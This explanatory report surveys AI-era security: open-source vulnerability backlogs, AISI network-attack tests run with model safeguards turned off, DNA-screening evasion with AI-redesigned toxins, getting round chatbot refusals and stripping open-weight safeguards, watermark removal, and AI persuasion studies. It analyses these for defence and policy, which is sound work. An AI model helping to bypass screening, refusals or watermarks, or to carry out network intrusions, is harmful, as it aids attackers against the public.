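
A company can search more code by running more copies of a model, but people then have to check each finding. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do this. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% as real flaws. Even if they did all of this after the April launch, they were reviewing only about 900 a month. At that pace, the remaining 31,590 findings would take almost three years.

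Skipping the review avoids the queue and gets reports out sooner, but the maintainers then have to do the checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a scanner that sends findings straight to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

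The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were minor and 9 were still awaiting assessment. Each false report took up a maintainer's time. Since October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made publicly. Curl is only one project, and flaws in it are probably hard to find because people have tested it so thoroughly.

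AI also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When a volunteer receives 40 reports that are all marked urgent, the ratings don't help them decide which to read first.

The AI Cyber Challenge showed that writing the repair is no longer the slowest part of fixing a vulnerability. The maintainer also has to check that the repair won't break other programs that rely on the code, and then prepare a release. Several maintainers told Anthropic they had too little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

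Companies can patch flaws much faster when they own the code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used the tool with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day in the open-source programme. Some of those flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers.

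More organisations are now paying for repairs. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports on one such effort by the software company Red Hat. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repairs installed. That seems the right change, because finding another 10,000 possible flaws would add little to open-source security while the last 30,000 are waiting for review.

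### What the head start bought

The head start was long enough for half of organisations to install the repair for any flaw that was handled without delay. If someone reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainers repaired it in two weeks, half of organisations would have installed the repair by about 17 July, assuming the median installation time of 87 days. GLM-5.3 became openly available in late September.

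Much widely used software did benefit, including Firefox. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. The maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, fixed a flaw that could have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of those fixes came from the project.

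On 2 November, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became openly available, 4,458 reported flaws in open-source software still had no patch. Some of these reports will turn out to be mistaken. Users also had more patches to install than before, because each of Microsoft's October patches had to reach the computers that needed it.

The backlog also makes it more likely that others will find the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

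A longer head start would not have helped open-source projects much. At about three repairs a day, they would have completed around 600 more in another six months, and clearing the backlog would have taken almost four years. Doubling the number of people who could review and repair flaws would probably have helped more than doubling the head start. Extra months might have been more useful to Mozilla and other companies that can repair their own code quickly.

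### Will defenders win in the long run?

The optimistic argument starts from the fact that a program has a limited number of flaws. Once its maintainers fix one, attackers can't use it against anyone who has updated. They can also search new code for flaws before release, when attackers haven't seen it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders benefited more than attackers from earlier flaw-finding tools, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. IFP thought that speeding up defence might be enough in cybersecurity, because defenders can deploy software quickly, but it also wanted controls on dangerous capabilities in parts of biology.

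How low the number of flaws can go depends on how many new ones programmers add. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its programmers add 10 a month, and its maintainers repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. After n months, the number left is

100 + 900 × 0.9ⁿ

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, AI helps fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, and programmers add 10 new ones a month. About 354 flaws remain after a year and 172 after two, and the number never falls below 100. If AI also catches 80% of new flaws before release, programmers add only 2 a month and the floor falls to 20. Prevention therefore matters more than repair in the long run, which is also a reason to move code to safer languages. Catanzaro (2026) writes in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* that even experienced developers of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, make dangerous mistakes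 all the time in languages such as C.

However, better models can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Mythos Preview found hundreds more in Firefox after Claude Opus 4.6 had searched it. The total number of flaws may be finite, but attackers can find more of them with each new model. Defenders would need a head start with each one until better models find few new flaws.

Even if the optimists are right about the end result, people can suffer a lot of harm before then. In the example, 354 flaws remain after a year, and attackers may need only one. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are optimistic overall, concede that earlier transitions were rough and recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Anthropic itself warns of new risks while AI finds flaws faster than people repair them. This concern about the next few years is compatible with optimism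 about where software security ends up.

AISI's tests on simulated networks suggest that the risk during this transition is growing quickly. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the earlier results, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the latest.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
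| Small, weakly defended company | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest network so far. It has stronger security than the company network, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours to get through it. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers should not get the same results from the public versions.

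Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the top difficulty level, so some targets are still too hard for it. If downloadable models continue to trail the leading models by the lag AISI has measured, one that matches GPT-6 Astra is a few months away.

### Equipment that cannot be updated

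A browser can receive a security patch automatically within days, so its makers mainly have to worry about flaws that attackers find first. A hospital scanner or factory controller may never get a patch, in which case every published flaw in it remains exploitable until someone replaces the machine.

The deadline for protecting such equipment is therefore earlier. An attacker needs only a model that can exploit published flaws, which is easier than discovering new ones. For equipment connected to the internet, that deadline had probably passed before GLM-5.3 came out. Old flaws are still useful to attackers, since nearly half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were added more than a year after publication.

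Faster repair elsewhere can put these machines at greater risk. Suppose a browser and a hospital scanner contain the same library. When the library's maintainers release a repair, the browser's users are soon safe, but attackers can study the repair to learn what is wrong with the scanner. The 90-day convention protects only people who can update within that time.

The most useful protections for such equipment work even while the flaw remains. Operators can disconnect a machine from the internet, limit which other computers can reach it, require staff to prove their identity in two ways, and keep records that reveal a break-in. Anthropic recommends several such measures because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

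The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. A hospital network that needs nine months for its repairs can't patch that quickly, but it could start reducing its exposure this week. That won't stop every attack, because the models got through Zero Energy's stronger controls. Hospitals also need to be able to treat patients while their computers are down, and to begin replacing the oldest machines now, since that will take the longest.

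## Screening and detecting dangerous pathogens

Public tests give a fair idea of when attackers can download a model that breaks into company networks. Planners have no similar estimate for models that could help with a biological attack, because a test on a computer covers only part of what the attacker has to do.

### How close the threat is

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about why a virology experiment went wrong, often with a photograph of the result. A question can have several right answers, and test-takers must pick all of them to get the mark. Richard Moulange, then a policy researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Wiblin in January 2026 that experts saw only questions on their own specialities and still scored 22%. Teams of experts reached about 40%.

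Models have since moved further ahead. The September 2026 score below comes from Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a related test on pathogens that experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

| Test | Human experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, early 2025 | 22% | about 45% (OpenAI's o3) |
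| Virology Capabilities Test, September 2026 | 22% | 58% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, November 2026 | 31% | 48–61% (13 models) |

These scores weaken an argument many experts used to make, that the need for practical know-how would protect the world from people who had only read textbooks. Models can now diagnose failures that specialists can't, but the scores don't show whether a beginner could act on the diagnosis.

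Novices gain a great deal from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. AI working alone often did better than novices using AI.

The advantage nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the 153-novice trial whose result most forecasters got wrong. The novices worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble parts of making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Very few finished the core tasks, with or without AI. The models had no safety filters, but they often gave wrong answers about materials. Both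 groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

The trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. So few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may help more, but a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

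Moulange thinks researchers have paid too much attention to novices. A complete beginner will probably fail even with good advice, and a state weapons programme may not need it, so AI will probably help people between those extremes the most. Anthropic's own trials with PhD-level biologists fit this view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little help, but Claude Opus 4.5 came close to a limit Anthropic had set in advance.

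AI can also design simple viruses. In September 2025, scientists announced that they had trained Evo 2, a model that reads and writes genetic sequences, on about 15,000 genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built some of the new genomes it produced. Many worked, and some outperformed their natural relatives, although the most unusual differed from any known virus by only about 7%. The work doesn't show that AI can design a virus that spreads among people, which is much harder to test than one that kills bacteria in a dish.

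Anthropic uses two thresholds for these dangers. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic science education make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed this threshold, but says it is hard to be fully confident either way. A model crosses the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

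In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 still produced few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. With Mythos 5.2, teams did in 16 hours what graders thought would otherwise take 15 working days, yet no team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below the higher threshold. He complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would put a model above it, and he doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

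For planning, it seems safest to assume that the deadline for defences against known pathogens has arrived, because a leading developer can't rule out that its models have the capability. This assumption may be too cautious about novices. The deadline for defences against new pathogens is unknown, and nobody should count on much warning.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone with a dangerous design on a computer still needs the physical DNA, and many laboratories buy theirs from specialist companies. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann et al.) calls this step a choke point. Screening orders here works no matter which AI model the customer used, even one with no safeguards.

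Screening software compares each DNA order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist decides whether the sequence is dangerous, and the company checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The company then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.

Many DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have followed a common screening procedure since 2009. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so screening 90% of the market may stop far fewer than 90% of determined attackers. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, so no outside company inspects the order. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), a 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of these machines to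 screen their customers. President Trump has since revoked that executive order.

Laws on DNA screening remain patchy. In January 2026, Moulange told Wiblin that the United States required screening for federally funded research, and that the European Union's planned Biotech Act included it as an option. The American requirement doesn't cover people who buy DNA with their own money, as an attacker presumably would. Moulange's organisation calculated that compulsory screening in Britain would be worth its cost even if no other country followed. In September, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American rules.

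Researchers have already used AI to get past this defence. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used it to write altered versions of the toxin ricin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening, The Tech (2025) reports. They took the result to a workshop that October, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council suggested that they might not want to distribute it.

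*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger test that followed. The researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, and thousands of the variants got through the screening software. They then worked with DNA companies to write and install patches, which greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their original function, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's summary of the work. The researchers used computer predictions to estimate that likelihood, so the study doesn't show how many variants would have been harmful.

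By the time the group published in October 2025, about two years after the first report, the patches were in use. This is close to an ideal use of a head start. It was possible because a few companies could protect all their customers by updating their own software, whereas a repair to hospital software has to reach every hospital.

The patches help with altered versions of known proteins. According to an expert comment collected by the Science Media Centre, it is harder to predict whether an entirely new protein would be dangerous when there is no known protein to compare it with. Newer AI models also need checking. In a test of whether AI could get viral designs past screening, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the result shows whether such a design would work, and intends to drop the test.

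### Finding an outbreak early

Screening can't stop every attack, or any natural outbreak, so health authorities also need to notice a new pathogen quickly. An ordinary laboratory test finds only the virus it was designed to detect. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for.

Staff collect sewage from a treatment plant or an aircraft, or nasal swabs from travellers. A laboratory extracts the genetic material, and a machine reads up to billions of short pieces of it. Software sets aside human and bacterial sequences, compares the rest with known viruses, and flags sequences that are unfamiliar, appear engineered or become more common each week. Scientists confirm the finding with a second test, and health officials start looking for patients.

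The number of people infected before the alarm is raised depends on how much virus they shed, how many sequences the laboratory reads and how long the process takes. To illustrate with invented numbers, take a city of one million people where infections double every three days. Suppose one sequence in 10 million comes from the virus when 1% of the city has been infected in the past week. Analysts need 100 such sequences to be sure, so they would have to read about a billion sequences, which costs $1,000.

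| Sequences read each week | Weekly cost | New infections that week when staff take the sample | The same if the alarm comes 2 days later | The same if the alarm comes 7 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 5,000 |

Reading ten times as many sequences allows detection about ten days earlier, because infections take that long to grow tenfold. Getting results in two days instead of seven allows detection five days earlier and may cost much less. At the higher sequencing level, covering 100 such cities would cost $52 million a year, excluding sampling and staff. A virus that leaves less trace in sewage would require more sequencing or take longer to detect.

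A swab from an infected traveller contains much more of the virus, so it needs less sequencing, but an infected person has to be among those tested. If one traveller in 1,000 is infected, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one case, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The CDC began collecting swabs from volunteers at American airports in 2021, at first to track coronavirus variants. A programme like this can't detect an outbreak abroad until an infected person boards a plane, so everybody gets less warning of outbreaks that start in countries with no monitoring of their own.

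In sewage monitoring, AI is most useful for analysing the sequences. Moulange considers sewage sequencing critical for detecting engineered threats, since these may not match anything in a database. A model trained on many genomes could recognise a suspicious sequence without a match. It could also reduce false alarms. If software examines a million unfamiliar sequences a week and wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff have to investigate ten false alarms every week. If it wrongly flags one in 10 million, they investigate about one every ten weeks. But AI can't collect sewage or persuade a city to take part. This physical and institutional work takes up most of the lead time for a monitoring network, so it has to start early.

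Early detection is only useful if someone can respond in time. In Snyder-Beattie's example of an engineered pathogen, health authorities had 30 days before it reached everyone. Detecting it when a tenth as many people had been infected would have given them 40 days. Ten more days isn't enough time to develop a vaccine, but it is plenty of time to hand out respirators that are already in storage.

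### Worse before it gets better

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues against the view that we should want advanced AI soon because it could protect humanity from engineered plagues. An AI model might refuse to help with weapons, but users can often get round refusals, and at least one competitor will probably be less careful. The main argument applies even if refusals work. If AI speeds up biology in general, everyone's knowledge grows, including that of a malicious scientist who never asks an AI for help.

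The essay supposes that, without AI, people would learn how to make an extinction-level pathogen within the next 100 years. If AI delivers a century of progress in a decade, they would learn this by 2036. AI could remove the danger completely only if it controlled all biological research, and by then people would no longer be in charge. A short gap between useful AI and all-powerful AI would limit the biological danger but leave little time to make the AI safe.

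One commenter replies that this treats AI as something people can only push forward or leave alone. Developers could also choose data and training that favour defensive work, and governments could use AI to watch for early signs of weapons work. The commenter expects this to provide a lot of time, though not unlimited time, but sees a danger in giving governments better surveillance and suggests using tools that outsiders can verify are limited to biology.

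Another commenter objects that the essay assumes AI will speed up research but not the management of its risks. Claude Mythos Preview could have been a disaster for software security, but a staged release let defenders use it first. Defenders in biology could get the same advantage, although they would need much longer to use it. According to a third reply, defence should eventually win in software, but nobody knows whether it will in biology, where defences are weaker. After COVID-19, governments mostly failed to invest in measures such as air filtering and continuous sewage monitoring.

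The essay argues persuasively that faster progress brings the danger sooner, but it is less convincing when it sets aside the balance between attack and defence. That balance matters because a new ability to make a pathogen does much less harm to people who already have masks, clean air and early warning.

Its best point is that faster scientific progress leaves less time to build defences. Suppose a worldwide detection network takes five years to build, however clever the AI. That is 5% of the time available if a century of progress in biology takes a century, but half if the same progress takes ten years. Starting to build the network now would remove this problem, but steering AI towards defence would not, because sites would still have to be equipped and staff trained.

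### Why restriction matters more here

Many researchers think attackers have a larger advantage in biology than in software. Defenders have to prepare for every pathogen an attacker might choose. A pathogen also spreads by itself, possibly before anyone has symptoms, and immunizing billions of people takes much longer than updating software. Attackers could also target crops and wild species.

Attackers also have disadvantages. They have to do difficult physical work without being noticed, and a contagious weapon may spread to their own side. Moulange thinks vaccines against whole virus families, and forensic methods that trace who engineered a pathogen, could deter states by making an attack less useful and harder to deny. Such deterrence would have little effect on a group that wants everyone to die. Masks and clean air leave attackers fewer options, but most countries don't have enough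 of either.

Hendrycks and colleagues' case for restricting access is therefore stronger here than in software. Building a stockpile takes more than a few months, so restrictions have to last longer and work at several points. Developers can limit access to models, and DNA synthesis companies can refuse orders. Governments then need to use the delay to build physical defences, or it will achieve little.

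Restrictions on models already have some effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists, some of them working for states, used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, a bird flu researcher could use only the company's weakest models because of the filters on stronger ones. In another, when Claude refused a request, a reselling service sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the service's accounts, but the operator was back within days.

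A filter also can't detect a user's purpose in asking a question. Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the August update to Fable 5's filters cut biology blocks by about 85% but still blocked virology and toxicology, which people who develop vaccines and detection systems need. Those researchers have to go through the verification programme described on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Moulange proposes giving biodefence researchers access to new models before the public. If verification is slow, restricting access will delay the defences that the restrictions are meant to allow time for.

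Open-weight models are harder to restrict. Moulange told Wiblin that most specialised biology tools are already completely open, and that a little further training can remove a downloadable chatbot's refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Reversing this omission now costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, but if computing power for a given price effectively grows tenfold each year, a cost of $300,000 falls to $3,000 in two years. Moulange proposes giving a technical group 12 months to find safeguards that last. If the group fails, developers and funders should stop relying on model safeguards and put the money into other defences.

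## Marking the origin of media, and AI persuasion

Defenders against faked media have mostly tried to show where images, recordings and videos come from (their provenance). They can attach a signed record to the file or hide a mark in the content itself. Faking a photograph doesn't require a laboratory or a supplier, so there are no orders to screen.

### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Products that use it call the records Content Credentials. When someone takes a picture, a camera that follows the standard calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. The camera stores the hash with the time and the type of device, and signs the record with a secret key. If the photographer crops the picture, the editing program adds a second signed record, which lists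 the change and refers to the first. An AI image generator adds a similar record that identifies the image as synthetic. A platform that receives the file can check the signatures against a list of trusted signers, recalculate the hash and show viewers a label.

Forging such a record is hard, but anyone can remove one by taking a screenshot, which copies the picture without its metadata. Platforms remove the records too. In a Washington Post test listed in the AI Incident Database, reporters uploaded an AI video to eight large social platforms. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube added a warning, inside a description that viewers had to open. According to the marketing company Make Influence, most platforms strip the metadata when they compress an uploaded file, even if they just used it to apply their own label. Anyone who then downloads the video and posts it elsewhere passes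 on an unmarked copy.

Companies also use different markers. The photo standards body IPTC explains that Meta AI identifies its images with a standard metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't check, so those platforms missed images that Instagram recognised.

Most cameras don't sign anything, so a missing signature tells a viewer very little. Suppose half the photos of some event are fake, and no fake has a valid camera signature:

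| Share of real photos that are signed | Chance that an unsigned photo is real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* lists Google's Pixel 10 as the first phone to sign every photo, so the world is probably still near the top row. A valid signature is useful evidence even now, but it proves only that a particular device took the picture. For example, someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen.

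### Invisible watermarks

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. For images, one neural network alters the pixels too slightly for people to see, and another is trained to recognise the pattern even after cropping or compression.

A text watermark makes the model slightly favour some tokens (words or parts of words) over others. Suppose a secret key marks half of the possible tokens as preferred at each step, and a different half each time. A human writer would use preferred tokens about 50% of the time, and a watermarked model might use them 65% of the time. In a text of 200 tokens, a person would use 130 or more preferred tokens by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a text of 50 tokens, a person would use 33 or more about once in 60 texts, so a platform that checks millions of posts would wrongly flag far too many human ones.

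*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models. Critics said that watermarking must make the writing worse because it influences word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens (about 150 words), which is longer than most social media comments.

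People who make an effort can remove or avoid watermarks. They can ask a second model to paraphrase a text or redraw an image. Anyone who runs an open-weight generator can delete the code that adds the watermark, or choose a generator that never had one.

Detectors that look for traces of AI without relying on a mark tend to perform much worse on new fakes than on the ones their developers tested. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected fakes that were circulating online and found that a standard accuracy score for open-source detectors fell by 45 to 50% compared with older tests. In August 2026, the publication Indicator looked for 13 companies' own detectors, found six, and fooled five of them.

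### Fakes came first

By 2022, people were already unable to reliably tell synthetic faces from real ones. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to classify faces as real or synthetic. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A separate group that received training scored only 59%.

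Fake voices took longer to become convincing. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai and colleagues, 2023) found that listeners caught 73% of fake clips. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognised cloned voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. The two studies used different recordings, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much the fakes improved.

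*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that people detected deepfake videos with 57% accuracy, which was not clearly better than chance. Those experiments came before Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which let the public generate whole scenes with sound in 2025.

The table counts from February 2022, when Nightingale and Farid published their result:

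| Step in marking | Date | Months after February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and media companies found C2PA | February 2021 | −12 |
| Google launches SynthID | August 2023 | 18 |
| Leica sells the first camera that signs photos | October 2023 | 20 |
| TikTok starts reading Content Credentials | May 2024 | 27 |
| EU and California require generators to mark their output | August 2026 | 54 |
| California's rules for large platforms begin | January 2027 | 59 |
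| California's rules for cameras begin | January 2028 | 71 |

TikTok said it was the first social platform to support the standard, according to TechYes' *TikTok is adding an ‘AI-generated’ label to watermarked third-party content*. Engineers had started in time, but most of the delay came afterwards, while camera makers, AI developers and platforms each decided whether to adopt a system that works only if the others adopt it too.

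### The rules in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The marks must be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies the lower figure applies.

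The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to label them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary guide to complying with the rules. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the code's approach as multi-layered, with signed metadata as one layer, so a file that loses one mark may keep another. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's partners in its work on transparency tools such as SynthID. With a shared watermark, platforms would not have to check for a different one from each developer.

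California's law took effect at about the same time, and legislators rewrote it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the original law covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. Since 30 September it has covered any generator the public can use in California. Developers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must embed a hidden mark that is extremely hard to remove and provide a free tool for reading it. Unlike the EU's rules, the law doesn't cover text, as the National Law Review points out.

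Until the rules for platforms begin in January, a Californian who wants to know whether a video is synthetic may have to run it through the developer's tool. Starting in January, platforms must detect and disclose the marks, and sites that host downloadable models may not distribute generators that don't comply, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. That should make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't remove the copies people already have. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and TechInformed reports that each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted all year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large platform could easily afford.

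Indicator's audits found that platforms left much AI-generated media unlabelled. In March 2026 Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. All but Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which used 516 posts. Both audits came before the new laws and tested the easy case, media made with tools from large companies that had promised to cooperate.

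Advertisers seem to be worse at disclosing AI use. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by Resemble AI, which sells detection software and so has an interest in the result. Some flagged files may have been genuine, but that could hardly explain a disclosure rate of 0.06%.

Platforms are still changing how they label AI content. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a trial of automatic detection. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram is putting more of the responsibility on creators. That may work for honest creators, but anyone trying to deceive people will leave the label off.

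### What late marking is worth

If the deadline for marking media was when people stopped being able to recognise fakes, marking missed it by more than four years for faces and by at least a year for voices and video. Marking can still prevent some of the harm from future fakes.

How much labelling protects viewers depends on every step from the AI tool to the viewer. Suppose 70% of misleading AI videos come from tools that mark their output, and half of viewers notice labels. If platforms label 14% of marked videos, as Instagram did with images, labels protect viewers in 0.7 × 0.14 × 0.5, or about 5%, of cases. At LinkedIn's rate of 67%, the figure rises to 23%. Even if platforms labelled every marked video, it would reach only 35%, because some tools don't mark their output and some viewers don't notice labels. Improving the platforms is the easiest gain available, because developers are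 already marking the videos. However, viewers who get used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled video is real.

Rijo (2026), in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, reports a large drop in clicks when an advertisement was labelled as AI. The result doesn't transfer directly to political media, because a person who avoids a labelled advertisement may still believe a labelled video about a politician.

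Some people think fakes do more harm by casting doubt on genuine recordings than by deceiving people. A fake misleads people about one event, but once everybody knows convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss any real recording. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had watched it on video. The experiments came before realistic AI video was widely available, and video may since have become easier to dismiss.

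Nobody has measured the two harms on a common scale, so the claim that doubt is the larger one is unproven, but which harm is larger affects what to build first. Marking AI output can't help someone prove that a recording is genuine. Signing real recordings can, even if every forger uses an unmarked generator. California's timetable leaves signing real recordings until last, but news agencies, police forces and human rights groups can start signing their own footage without waiting for anyone else to buy new cameras.

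### When people know they are talking to AI

Marking the origin of media is little help against AI persuasion, because a chatbot can change people's minds with arguments, true or false, even when they know it is a chatbot.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the change compared with people who chatted about something unrelated:

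| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

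AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. AI limited to human speed and length only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

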